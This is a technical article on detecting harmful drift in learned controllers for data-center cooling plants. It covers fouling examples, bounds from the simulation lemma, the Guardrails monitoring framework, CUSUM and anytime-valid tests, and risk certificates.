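This is partly because even the ideal controller in the simulation reduced the share of time above the threshold only from 48.2% to 41.3%, so a few wrong decisions could do little harm. At ordinary drift the errors were also balanced, with about as many unnecessary interventions as missed ones. In a server hall, cooling matters far more, and a thermometer that reads low pushes every decision in the same direction. The result is a good reason not to treat every changed decision as a failure, but it doesn't apply to a plant with little margin. Saad Saoud also found that taking the median of the last three readings, a standard precaution against bad ones, raised the disagreement from 2.59% to 6.31% without improving the outcome.

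Ruchkin and colleagues propose working out when the failure of each assumption behind a guarantee could cause harm. For example, it doesn't matter whether the underwater craft's detector might have missed an obstacle while the craft has one in view. An operator could apply the same method to chillers, since a second chiller's full capacity matters only when the load is too high for the first.

Safety monitors typically compare a system's state with fixed thresholds, as Ruchkin and colleagues note, and a plant can deteriorate a long way before it reaches one. Sudden, severe changes do set off alarms. If coolant stops flowing to a dense rack, for example, a temperature alarm will go off within a minute or so. Slower deterioration can also trigger a warning at sites that already compare energy use with an estimate of what the fallback would have used, or that set alarms on valve positions and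 pump speeds as well as temperatures.

### Optimizers run close to the limits

Suppose that warmer supply air always saves energy. The warmest setting allowed then uses the least energy. Designers keep the policy slightly below that limit to allow for prediction errors, but this margin uses extra energy, so a policy rewarded for saving energy will keep it as small as the designers permit.

Let $m$ be the capacity available divided by the capacity needed. The plant can lose a fraction

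$$1 - \frac{1}{m}$$

of its capacity before it falls short. The fixed pump speeds at Frontier, the Oak Ridge supercomputer, give 2.9 times the minimum safe flow, so the flow could drop by about 66% before the equipment was at risk. If a learned policy ran the same pumps at 1.1 times the minimum (an invented figure), a drop of 9% would be enough, unless the controller corrected the speed in time.

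In some controllers the allowance depends on statistical uncertainty. Luo and colleagues trained a group of neural networks on the same records and had the controller reject any action for which

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma > u,$$

where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction of a quantity such as a temperature, $\sigma$ is the spread of their predictions, $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution, and $u$ is the limit. As records accumulate, the networks tend to agree more closely and the allowance shrinks, even if most of the records date from before a chiller fouled.

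Some learned policies save energy without giving up margin. Zhang and colleagues' best policy made the chilled water colder than the rules did, which leaves more room for the water to warm up, although it also slowed the fans. Two policies that save the same amount of energy can therefore tolerate very different amounts of wear.

### An invented example with two chillers

A plant has two chillers, each able to remove 1,000 kW of heat, and a learned policy that runs both of them all summer. During validation the load peaked at 1,800 kW, and the policy kept every temperature within its limit. Over the following year, fouling reduces each chiller's capacity by 12%, so together they can remove only 1,760 kW.

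| Heat load | Clean plant | Fouled plant | Water temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 kW | 800 kW spare | 560 kW spare | Normal |
| 1,700 kW | 300 kW spare | 60 kW spare | Normal |
| 1,760 kW | 240 kW spare | Nothing spare | Normal |
| 1,800 kW | 200 kW spare | 40 kW short | Rises |

With $m = 2{,}000/1{,}800$, the plant could lose 10% of its capacity and still meet the validated peak load of 1,800 kW. It has lost 12%, which leaves 1,760 kW. The loss doesn't show in the temperatures until the load exceeds that capacity. Heat then accumulates, at up to 40 kW when the load reaches the validated peak, and the policy fails at a load it handled during the test.

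The failure also develops slowly. If the cooling loop holds 20 metric tons of water, 40 kW of surplus heat warms it by about 1.7 °C an hour. At that rate, a half-hour peak might pass without an alarm, but a four-hour peak would add nearly 7 °C. The actual warming would be somewhat slower, because chillers remove more heat from warmer water.

With both chillers at full output, no controller could make up the 40 kW shortfall, so handing control to the rules at that point would not help. The operators would have an hour and three quarters to shed load or find more cooling if the rules had kept the water 3 °C below its limit, but only about 17 minutes if the learned policy had kept it 0.5 °C below.

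A policy that switches one chiller off at light loads could run short of cooling earlier. Luo and colleagues had to keep chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours, so before stopping one, their controller had to check that the others could carry the load for the next two hours. In the invented plant, a policy that still assumed 1,000 kW per chiller might stop the second one when the load was about to reach 950 kW. The remaining chiller would be 70 kW short, and the water would warm by about 6 °C over two hours. Without the two-hour restriction, the second chiller could start again, and the only trace would be that it ran more often than before.

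### Local loops compensate

When a machine deteriorates, the local loops that hold the policy's setpoints drive it harder, and the temperature stays where it was.

*Results from Simulation and Laboratory Testing of Air Handling Unit* (Castro, Schein and colleagues, 2003) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested this on two identical air handlers. In January, the researchers made one unit's supply-air thermometer read 2.8 °C too high. That unit let in more cold outdoor air until the false reading matched the setpoint, so the air it supplied was colder than the setpoint. For the first six hours of the working day, the outdoor air was between −12 and 0 °C, and the two units' dampers were in nearly the same position because a little extra air that cold was enough to bring the false reading down to the setpoint. The difference became clear only in the afternoon,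 when the outdoor air was warmer.

Castro and colleagues tested programs designed to find such faults. The programs found many kinds but missed some, either because the control system masked the fault or because commercial systems don't commonly have the sensor needed to detect it.

Fouling can stay hidden in the same way. In a laboratory experiment, *The impact of fouling on the condenser*, researchers gradually blocked the airflow through a refrigeration unit's condenser and measured the unit's pressure, compressor power and efficiency. They held the room at about 21 °C, so a room thermometer would not have revealed the blockage. *A Novel Semi-Supervised Data-Driven Method for Chiller Fault Diagnosis with Unlabeled Data* (2020) classes condenser fouling and slow refrigerant leaks as "soft faults", which can go unnoticed for a long time while the chiller wastes energy.

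The rules would also use more energy on a fouled plant, so higher energy use doesn't by itself show that the policy has gone wrong. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the rules used 1,000 kWh an hour on the clean plant and the policy used 950. A year later, under the same load and weather, the policy uses 1,090. If the rules would now use 1,150, the policy has kept its 5% advantage, and the plant needs cleaning. If the rules would use 1,080, the policy is now worse than the rules. The temperature and electricity meter readings could be identical in both cases.

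### Some faults appear only at rare peaks

On July 19, 2022, when London reached a record 40 °C, the two data centers serving Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals both failed. Each was meant to be the other's backup, but the same heat hit both. Most of the hospitals' clinical computer systems went down, and recovery took several weeks. In its *Review of the Guy's and St Thomas' IT Critical Incident* (2023), the hospitals' NHS trust blames sub-optimal cooling, ageing technology, divided responsibilities and too little action to cool the sites on the day. Computer Weekly reports that people raised concerns about one site's cooling in 2018 and that nobody fully acted on them. In June 2026, the chillers at a hospital data center in Portsmouth, England, stopped working during record heat, according to ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026).

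None of the causes in the London review involves a learned controller. The incident is relevant because a cooling system can have a serious weakness for years that becomes apparent only on a single day. An operator who judges a policy by its record would have the same difficulty detecting such a weakness. By the statistical "rule of three", after $n$ independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For two years without a failure, or 730 days, that limit is 0.4% per day, which still allows about 1.5 failures a year. Hot days also come in clusters, so 730 days contain much less independent evidence than the formula assumes.

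Field tests tend to be short by this standard. Luo and colleagues ran each of their trials for three months, in the season between warmer and cooler weather. The range of conditions made them more confident that the policy would work all year. That is reasonable for average savings, but a three-month period chosen at random has about a one-in-four chance of including the hottest day of the year.

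### The policy collects data only where it operates

A plant's records show only what happened under the settings its controller chose. Luo and colleagues trained a model on less than a year of data from a rule-based controller, which had kept many of the controls at the same value throughout. The model predicted the plant's behavior well, but its predictions often didn't change when the researchers varied the settings in its input. It had learned to predict energy use from conditions such as weather and load, without learning what the controls did. The researchers caught this with a few dozen tests, in which they changed one setting at a time and compared the prediction with what engineers expected.

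Choosing better inputs helped, but the model still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team finally trained only on data from the learned controller, which had deliberately tried different settings. They discarded the records from rule-based control, even though there were about ten times as many of them.

Zhang and colleagues define the error of such a model as the gap between an action's true return and the model's estimate, averaged over the mix of states and actions the new policy produces. The error can be large if the records contain few of those states and actions.

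A learned policy can become wrong without detection because it rarely tries settings other than the ones it prefers. Suppose it once found that water at 18 °C used less energy than water at 16 °C, and has stayed near 18 °C ever since. Then a technician replaces a pump, and 16 °C becomes the better choice. The model's predictions near 18 °C may remain accurate, so its routine quality measures may remain good too, even though its estimate for 16 °C is still based on the old pump. Occasional experiments with other settings would reveal this, but operators have good reason to restrict experiments on a working plant.

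One common safeguard makes this problem worse. In a method that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model treats any poorly recorded combination of state and action as a dead end with a penalty, so the policy learns to avoid it. This sensibly guards against unfamiliar settings, but it also keeps the policy from trying them, so an improvement in one of them would go unnoticed.

### How far theory can extend an old validation

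If the plant has changed only slightly, one might hope to prove that the policy's performance can have changed only slightly too. A result from reinforcement learning called the simulation lemma does this. It compares the return $J(\pi)$ of a policy in the real system with its return $\hat{J}(\pi)$ in a model, and the plant as it was during validation can play the part of the model. With rewards between 0 and 1,

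$$\left|J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward, and $\epsilon_T$ is the largest error in the transition probabilities, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. If 1% of the probability is on the wrong next states, $\epsilon_T$ is 0.02, because the sum counts that 1% twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus.

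With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, an unchanged reward, and this 1% transition error, the highest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, and the lemma's bound on the change in return is 99. A policy that earned 100 in validation could therefore earn only 1 on the changed plant without violating the bound. The version that Zhang and colleagues use has a larger constant, and its model-error term alone is 198, nearly twice the highest possible return.

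Part of this is loose arithmetic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the standard proof adds a fresh 1% error at every step, and that these errors soon add up to more than the total probability. By tracking how much of the two distributions still overlaps, they obtained

$$\left|J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

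For the same numbers, this bound is about 50. They also proved that no better bound is possible from this information alone, by constructing a case that reaches it. In that case, the system has a 1% chance at each step of entering a zero-reward state that it never leaves. With a decision every five minutes, this would happen after a little more than eight hours on average.

A cooling plant that trips can restart, so real losses should be much smaller than the bound, which has to cover the worst possible change. To guarantee a return within 4 of the forecast, an operator would need a transition error below about 0.04%. Showing that a policy still beats the rules is even harder, because the forecast for the rules may also be wrong.

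The lemma's error measure suits cooling plants poorly. If a plant changes so that its water ends every step exactly 0.1 °C warmer than it used to, the old and new predictions never coincide, so $\epsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2, although the change may be harmless. Bounds for systems that respond smoothly can account for the size of the difference, but using them requires establishing how smoothly the plant responds, including near its capacity. A bound on energy use also gives no assurance about peak temperatures unless the reward includes them.

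*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second form of the lemma that replaces the worst error anywhere with the error over the recorded states and actions. It adds a term for how far the policy being evaluated departs from the one that collected the data. This is closer to what an operator can measure, but it can miss errors in conditions the records don't cover. In the invented chiller example, the water temperature below 1,760 kW behaves just as it did before the fouling. The average error in predicting it would be zero over an ordinary month, because the errors would occur only above 1,760 kW and that month would have no such hours.

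Zhang and colleagues argue that a digital twin kept up to date with sensor data will approach the real plant and so tighten the bound. This is true in the limit, but their error term is the maximum over all states and actions, and records from ordinary operation may not reduce that maximum. Without new measurements from the changed plant, theory cannot usefully extend the old validation.

### Rules go out of date too

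One could object that if old evidence is a reason to distrust a learned policy, it is also a reason to distrust a rule-based controller. For example, a rule that starts the second chiller at 900 kW works when the first has a capacity of 1,000 kW, but starts it too late once fouling has reduced that capacity to 880 kW. Luo and colleagues found that the rule-based controller in their trials broke the specified limits on temperatures and other readings about as often as the learned one did, partly because some of the limits were too tight.

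Rules can also become wrong without setting off an alarm, though their failures are usually said to be easier to understand. They generally have wider margins than learned policies because engineers write them without knowing exactly how the plant will perform. The extra margin uses more energy, as at Frontier. Recommissioning can remove much of it, and a cautious learned policy may then have a wider margin than the rules.

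Rule-based controls can fail as silently as a learned policy. ES Magazine describes a building whose conventional controls ran the fans continuously and overcooled the whole building, so the heating ran all night to compensate. The building stayed comfortable, which hid the waste. Faults in rules are easier to diagnose once someone looks, because an engineer can read the fan schedule or the 900 kW threshold and change it. In a learned policy, the equivalent of that threshold may be spread across thousands of network weights, and finding the fault can require tests that change one setting at a time, like those Luo and colleagues had to build.

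## Detecting harmful drift from live data

Operators will not repeat a full validation every week, so they have to detect harmful drift from readings taken while the policy runs the plant. They have to choose readings that would change if the policy went wrong, and then decide how large a change should raise an alarm.

### What an operator can watch

The easiest check is whether the policy's recent inputs, such as loads, weather and temperatures, resemble those in the validation data. An operator can also watch the setpoints the policy chooses, the model's uncertainty estimate, the gap between the model's predictions and the meter readings, and results such as kW per ton or the time racks spend close to a temperature limit. The entries below are inferences from how the equipment works, not measurements.

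| Signal | Heat wave | Fouled condenser | Chilled-water thermometer starts to read low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Clear change | Little change | Little change, since the local loop holds the reading |
| Chosen setpoints | May change | Little change | Little change |
| Model uncertainty | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| Energy compared with prediction | Off if the model extrapolates badly | Higher | Lower |
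| Results | Savings may shrink | More energy, same temperatures | Less energy, warmer racks |

If the water thermometer reads low, the local control loop lets the water get warmer than intended, the chillers use less electricity, and the policy seems to have improved. An operator who looks only for rising energy use would miss the fault, so a test on energy should also flag unexplained savings.

Prediction errors are the best signal for fouling, provided the model making the predictions stays fixed. A model that retrains every day, as Luo and colleagues' did, learns the effects of fouling as they develop, so its errors stay small while the plant's performance declines. An operator can avoid this by keeping a frozen copy of the model from the time of validation and using it only for comparison.

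The percentage of chiller capacity in use is a more informative result than the water temperature. In the hypothetical two-chiller plant, a load of 1,200 kW would use 60% of capacity when the chillers are clean and 68% when they are fouled. An operator who charts that percentage at a given load could see the lost capacity on an ordinary day, months before peak load exposes it.

### The Guardrails framework

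*How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Guardrails, a framework for monitoring learned controllers in operating systems, the software that shares out a computer's processor, memory and storage. Each guardrail pairs a property that should hold with an action to take when it doesn't. The framework lists six properties, and the right-hand column adds a possible equivalent of each for a cooling plant.

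| Property | Example for an operating system | Equivalent in a cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | A long run of unfamiliar inputs suggests a need to retrain | Load and weather stay inside the operating envelope |
| Similar inputs give similar decisions | Noisy measurements don't upset network congestion control | A flicker of 0.1 °C doesn't start a chiller |
| Outputs stay within legal bounds | A program receives no more memory than exists | Setpoints stay in the range the equipment accepts |
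| Decisions are good enough | A cache does better than discarding items at random | The policy uses less energy than the rules |
| Decisions cost less than they gain | The model's computing time is shorter than the time it saves | Computing and upkeep cost less than the saved energy |
| Fairness and liveness | No task waits too long for the processor | No rack stays hot so that the others can save energy |

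The last three properties concern the behavior of the whole system, so an operator could also check them under hand-written rules. Saxena and colleagues point out that existing operating systems would sometimes fail these checks, and that engineers hold learned policies to a stricter standard.

When a property fails, the framework offers four actions. It can report the failure by logging the inputs and the system's state, which suits early warnings such as a change in inputs. It can replace the learned policy with a known safe one. It can request offline retraining on newer data. It can also lower the priority of some tasks, or stop them, to free resources. Saxena and colleagues would reserve this last action for cases where falling back to a safe policy isn't feasible. The equivalent in a data center would be to postpone computing jobs or move them elsewhere.

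A programmer writes each guardrail as a rule, such as "latency is at most 20 milliseconds", and a trigger that determines when to check it. The trigger can be a timer or a call to a particular function. Separating the two lets the programmer limit monitoring overhead by checking less often. The rules read their data from a shared store, so one rule can combine measurements from several parts of the system. The earlier SOL framework ties its checks to individual learned controllers, which makes system-wide properties harder to express.

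The team tested one guardrail on LinnOS, a learned controller for flash storage. LinnOS uses the latencies of recent requests and the number still pending to predict whether a drive will answer the next request quickly. If it predicts a slow answer, it withdraws the request and sends it to another drive that has a copy of the data. A false submit is a request that LinnOS predicted would be fast but that turned out to be slow. The guardrail checked once a second whether false submits exceeded 5%. If they did, it switched the model off and returned the system to its default behavior.

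The guardrail triggered partway through the run, and from then on the moving average of storage latency was lower than for LinnOS without the guardrail. The mechanism worked, but Saxena and colleagues show this in one graph and report no average latencies, repeated runs or count of false triggers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

They also don't say how many requests they used for each check against the 5% limit. With 100 requests and an acceptable true rate of 4%, the measured rate would exceed 5% by chance in about one check in five. With 10,000 requests, this would almost never happen. A fixed limit therefore needs a statistical justification that takes the number of requests into account.

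With several guardrails, correcting one violation may also cause another, and the system could swing back and forth between them. In slides for a talk on the framework, Saxena and colleagues add a check, run every ten seconds, that the model is outperforming the default. This property matters most for an energy-saving policy, but it is also the hardest to measure because the default isn't running at the time.

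### Uncertainty as a warning signal

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) tested whether a system could use signs of uncertainty to decide when to stop using its learned policy and switch to a fallback. The test case was video streaming, where a program picks the resolution of each four-second piece of video according to recent network speeds. The learned policy was Pensieve, trained by reinforcement learning. The fallback was Buffer-Based, a simple rule based on how much video the player has stored.

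They compared three signals:

- Unfamiliar inputs. A classifier learned a boundary around the network speeds in the training data. After three unfamiliar samples in a row, the system switched to the fallback.
- Disagreement among policies. The team trained five copies of Pensieve that differed only in their random starting weights, discarded the two most extreme outputs at each step, and measured how far the other three differed in their choice of action.
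- Disagreement among value estimates. Five networks estimated the future reward of a single policy, and the team measured their spread in the same way.

For a fair comparison, they set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well on the kind of network Pensieve had trained on. They had six sets of network data, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial, which gave 30 combinations in which the training and test sets differed. They compared the results on a scale where choosing resolutions at random scores 0 and Buffer-Based scores 1.

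Pensieve beat the fallback in all six cases where training and test data matched. The protected versions scored between the two because they sometimes switched to the fallback unnecessarily. When the data differed, unprotected Pensieve usually scored below the fallback and sometimes below random choice. All three signals improved its worst, average and median scores. Detecting unfamiliar inputs gave the highest average and worst-case scores, while detecting disagreement among value estimates gave the highest scores in favorable cases.

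Disagreement among policies did much worse on average, scoring below random choice, although its median score was marginally the best of the three. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies had learned different but equally good policies. They would then disagree even on familiar networks, and the calibration would have set the threshold too high to catch real problems. Cooling plants probably have the same problem, because different combinations of water temperature and fan speed can use nearly the same energy. The neural networks in Luo and colleagues' controller are more like the value estimates, since they predict measurable quantities such as temperature.

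All three signals depend on what the policy observes, and none compares a prediction with what happened next. This hardly matters in video streaming, where network speed is both what changes and the policy's main input. But in a data center, a fouling condenser might not trigger any of the signals if the policy's inputs stay familiar.

*LDOS*, a later article by the Guardrails team for SIGOPS, an association of operating-system researchers, describes a system that tracks outcomes more closely. It monitors whether decisions meet the needs of applications and retrains offline if they don't. The team has also begun to use formal verification, a mathematical check against a specification, to give feedback while a policy is training. This can remove some bad policies before they are used, but the check relies on a model of the system, so Saxena and colleagues still see a need for monitoring at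 run time.

### The cumulative-sum test

Whatever the operator watches, it fluctuates even when nothing is wrong. The cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they are too large to be chance. Let $e_t$ be the prediction error for energy at step $t$, and let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be its mean and standard deviation from a period when the policy was known to be good. The test standardizes each error and keeps two running sums that start at zero:

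$$y_t = \frac{e_t - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}, \qquad G_t^+ = \max(0,\; G_{t-1}^+ + y_t - k), \qquad G_t^- = \max(0,\; G_{t-1}^- - y_t - k).$$

An alarm goes off when either sum exceeds a threshold $H$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ at every step keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. Bourazas (2026) explains in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* that $k$ should be half the shift one wants to detect. For that size of shift, no test with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter average delay. The usual choice of $k = 0.5$ and $H = 5$ therefore targets a shift of one standard deviation.

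The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example in which the mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. At that point $G^+$ is 0.14.

| Reading | $y_t$ | $G_t^+$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The sum passes 5 at the twelfth reading, the fifth after the shift. Every reading is less than three standard deviations from the old mean, so an alarm that checked each reading separately against that limit would not have gone off. The chapter also gives the average number of readings before an alarm, converted to time in the two right-hand columns below.

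| Shift, in standard deviations | Single reading beyond 3 | Cumulative sum | Five-minute data | Daily averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 39 hours | 15 months |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 3 hours | 38 days |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 52 minutes | 10 days |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 20 minutes | 4 days |

With the usual settings, five-minute data would produce four or five false alarms a week, which operators would soon learn to ignore. Daily averages would produce one every 15 months but delay detection by ten days. That delay is acceptable for fouling, which develops over months, but not for a stuck valve, so fast temperature alarms have to remain in place.

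Averaging the errors over each day also removes some of the noise, so a standard deviation represents less energy. Suppose the daily errors have a standard deviation of 1% of energy use (an invented figure). If a policy's savings fell from 4% to 2%, the shift would be two standard deviations, and the test would detect it in about four days. If the standard deviation were 4%, the same loss would be a shift of half a standard deviation and would take 38 days to detect.

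Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but modestly increases the detection delay. By a standard approximation, going from $H = 5$ to $H = 8$ lengthens the interval between false alarms from 465 readings to about 9,500, which is about a month of data at one reading every five minutes. The delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift grows from about 10 readings to 16. After a restart, when a fault is more likely, an operator can also start both sums at $H/2$ instead of zero. With $H = 5$, this shortens the average delay from 10.4 readings to 6.35, but it also shortens the interval between false alarms from 465 readings to 430.

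### Correlated readings, seasons and many signals

The table assumes that successive readings are independent, but readings from a cooling plant are autocorrelated. Each tends to resemble the one before because water and air change temperature slowly. If the error stays one standard deviation above its mean for an hour, twelve five-minute readings each add 0.5 to the sum, for a total of 6, which is enough for an alarm. A passing cloud or a short computing job could cause this in a healthy plant.

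When the correlation between neighboring readings is $\phi$ and fades steadily with distance, $n$ readings contain roughly as much information about the average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\phi}{1+\phi}$$

independent ones. With $\phi = 0.95$, a day's 288 readings are worth about seven. Averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of 2.7, not the 17 that independence would give.

Widening the alarm limits can make false alarms rare again, but detection then takes longer. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) calculates the delay for a test that monitors the ratio of two quantities, such as kW per ton, one sample at a time. In one setting, with false alarms held at one per 200 samples, raising the autocorrelation from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the average delay from 40.9 to 75.4 samples.

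Another remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one and apply the test to the prediction errors. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) cites studies of this approach going back to at least the 1990s. The errors are close to independent, but removing the correlation also removes much of a lasting shift. With $\phi = 0.7$, only 30% of the shift remains after the first reading. Because the errors are less noisy than the readings, a shift of one standard deviation in the readings becomes a shift of about 0.42 standard deviations in the errors, which the usual test would need more than 38 readings to find.

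Seasons cause correlation over longer periods. A test on raw energy use would raise an alarm every summer. Testing the prediction error of a model that accounts for weather and load is better, but only if the model's training data include a summer. A model frozen after a three-month trial like Luo and colleagues' could be inaccurate in its first heat wave even if the plant were in perfect condition. The operator would have to treat that summer's alarms as possible signs of model error until the plant had a full year of data.

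False alarms also become more frequent as a site monitors more signals. If 300 independent signals each produced a false alarm every 465 readings, the plant would have one about every eight minutes on five-minute data. Bringing the whole set back to one per 465 readings would require a threshold of about 10.7 for each signal, and the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift would only roughly double, to 22 readings. In a real plant, though, the signals aren't independent, and one hot afternoon can set off dozens of alarms together. An operator would do better to test a few overall measures, such as total energy and the hottest rack's temperature, and use the other signals to locate the fault after one of those tests raises an alarm.

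### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

A cumulative-sum test will eventually give a false alarm, even if the plant is healthy. Repeating an ordinary statistical test has the same problem. An operator who tested at the 5% level every day would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent tests. An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm to at most a chosen $\delta$, however often anyone checks it.

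Many of these tests rest on a test martingale, which is easiest to understand as a gambler's capital. Suppose that in a healthy plant at most 10% of days bring some rack within half a degree of its limit. A gambler starts with $K_0 = 1$ and bets every day that such days are more common than that. On a bad day the capital triples, and on a good day it shrinks to 7/9 of its value. In a healthy plant with a 10% chance of a bad day, the expected multiplier is

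$$0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{7}{9} = 1,$$

so the gambler expects to gain nothing. Ville's inequality, a theorem about such fair games, states that the chance of the capital ever reaching $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. If it reaches 20, the operator can reject the claim that the plant is healthy, with at most a 5% risk of ever doing so wrongly. If bad days actually make up 30% of the total, the capital typically gets there in about 20 days.

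The cumulative-sum test is closely related. With normally distributed errors and $k = 0.5$, $y_t - 0.5$ is the logarithm of the factor by which a fair bet on a shift of one standard deviation multiplies a gambler's capital. $G_t^+$ is thus the logarithm of that capital, except that the test resets the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The resets let the test respond quickly to a late change, but they also remove the guarantee about false alarms.

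The anytime guarantee depends on conditions that can easily fail in a cooling plant. In the example, the chance of a bad day must be at most 10% every day, whatever happened the day before. Hot days come in runs, so a bad day is more likely after another bad day, and the gambler could win even if the plant is healthy. *WATCH* (2025) discusses conformal test martingales, which rank how unusual each new observation is compared with earlier ones and bet that the ranks aren't random. The standard version tests whether the order of the data is irrelevant, but order matters in almost any series of plant temperatures. *WATCH* uses weights to adapt to mild shifts while still raising an alarm for severe ones, and it also tries to identify the cause. A plant operator would still have to remove the effects of weather, load and time of day before applying the test.

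### Testing for harm, not change

Something in a data center is always changing, so even a perfect test for change would be of limited use. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) instead tests for an increase in risk, the average loss that a model's errors cause. The test treats changes that lower the risk or raise it only slightly as benign, and the probability that it ever raises an alarm for a benign change is at most $\delta$.

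For a cooling policy, the loss $\ell_t$ could be 1 for an hour in which a rack comes too close to its limit and 0 otherwise. The risk $\rho$ is then the share of such hours. A policy that had $\rho_0 = 2\%$ in validation might have a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 3 percentage points. The operator computes an upper confidence bound on $\rho_0$ and a lower one on the average risk since deployment, and gives an alarm when

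$$\text{lower bound on } \bar\rho_t \;>\; \text{upper bound on } \rho_0 + \epsilon.$$

The test would not flag a heat wave that brings unfamiliar inputs but no extra risky hours. It would also miss a fouled condenser that doubled the share of risky hours from 2% to 4%. Choosing $\epsilon$ therefore means deciding how much deterioration the operator will tolerate. For energy, the natural tolerance is the policy's advantage over the rules, because the rules are better once the loss exceeds that advantage.

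*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai et al., 2026) uses the same definition of harm, but its $\bar\rho_t$ averages over the whole time since deployment, which makes late changes hard to detect. Suppose a policy with a validated risk of 2% and a tolerance of 3 points runs well for a year, and the risk then jumps to 12%. The average doesn't pass 5% for another 156 days, even if the operator knows every loss exactly. Restarting the average after each season would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Tests designed to detect a change at an unknown time suit this case better. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of one such test is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

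For physical systems, *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) likewise argues for monitoring safety directly, because unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to a safety violation. Its monitor keeps learning during operation and adjusts its margins as its predictions turn out right or wrong. But a record of results can also miss harm that hasn't happened yet. For example, the fouled chillers cause no risky hours until the load peaks. A monitor for a cooling plant should therefore count lost capacity as harm, even when every rack is cool.

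### The active risk certificate

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, connect monitoring to a decision. Their system first uses cheap signals, such as how far recent inputs have moved from the original ones, to estimate which kind of drift is under way. It then checks the actual risk with a few true outcomes, called labels, from the most recent 1,024 cases. It picks $n$ of these cases at random, obtains their labels, and computes the average loss $\hat\rho_t$. The certificate is an upper bound on the true average loss of the window:

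$$U_t = \hat\rho_t + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{6\,\delta_t}}, \qquad \delta_t = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 t^2}.$$

The square root term accounts for sampling error. The shrinking $\delta_t$ spreads the total error probability $\delta$ over all time steps, so the bound holds at every step simultaneously with probability at least $1 - \delta$. If $U_t$ is at most a target $\tau$, the model keeps running, with minor corrections if needed. If $U_t$ exceeds $\tau$, the system sends cases to a fallback and schedules the model to be retrained or replaced with an earlier version.

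The system picks the cases at random from a window that has already passed, so the bound doesn't need independent readings and would hold for autocorrelated plant data. It covers only that window and gives no assurance about the next hour.

The experiments used three streams of images with a target risk of 20%, $\delta = 0.05$ and a delay of 50 steps before each label arrived. In the Camelyon17 stream, which consists of tissue images from different hospitals, the results were:

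| Method | Steps with risk above target | Steps to recover | Cost | Interventions when already safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 | 5% |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 | 21% |
| Adapt at every step | 3 | 74 | 58.0 | 82% |
| Controller without certificate | 7 | 98 | 18.7 | 16% |
| Controller with certificate | 0 | 62 | 24.6 | 10% |

The improvement came from keeping the model out of use until labels confirmed that the risk had fallen. The certificate didn't speed up detection, which took 20 steps with it and 19 without. When labels were delayed by 100 steps, recovery took 78 steps and one violation occurred.

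The published formula doesn't fit these results. Lamaakal and colleagues request at most 64 labels at a time. With $n = 64$, the square root is at least 0.31, so $U_t$ is above the 0.20 target even if the model makes no errors. The system would then always be in fallback, yet it reportedly intervened in only 10% of the steps that were already safe. With no model errors, getting $U_t$ below 0.20 would take about 180 labels at the first step and about 370 by step 1,000. The experiments may have used a tighter bound or more labels than the paper describes. Until that is clear, the results support checking outcomes before trusting a model again, but they don't show that the stated guarantee is practical with so few labels.

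A cooling plant needs more checks because the tolerable risk is lower. Under the same formula, certifying that fewer than 5% of hours were risky takes more than 4,000 random checks with no bad result. This is easy if accurate sensors record every hour, but infeasible if each check needs a technician with a thermometer.

### When the monitor and the controller share a sensor

Every test so far assumes the readings are accurate. If the policy's thermometer slowly drifts until it reads 1 °C too low, the local control loop lets the air warm by 1 °C, and the reading stays the same. A cumulative-sum test on that reading stays near zero. A risk certificate based on the same thermometer would show no risky hours and indicate low risk with high confidence. More data wouldn't help, because the error is in every reading.

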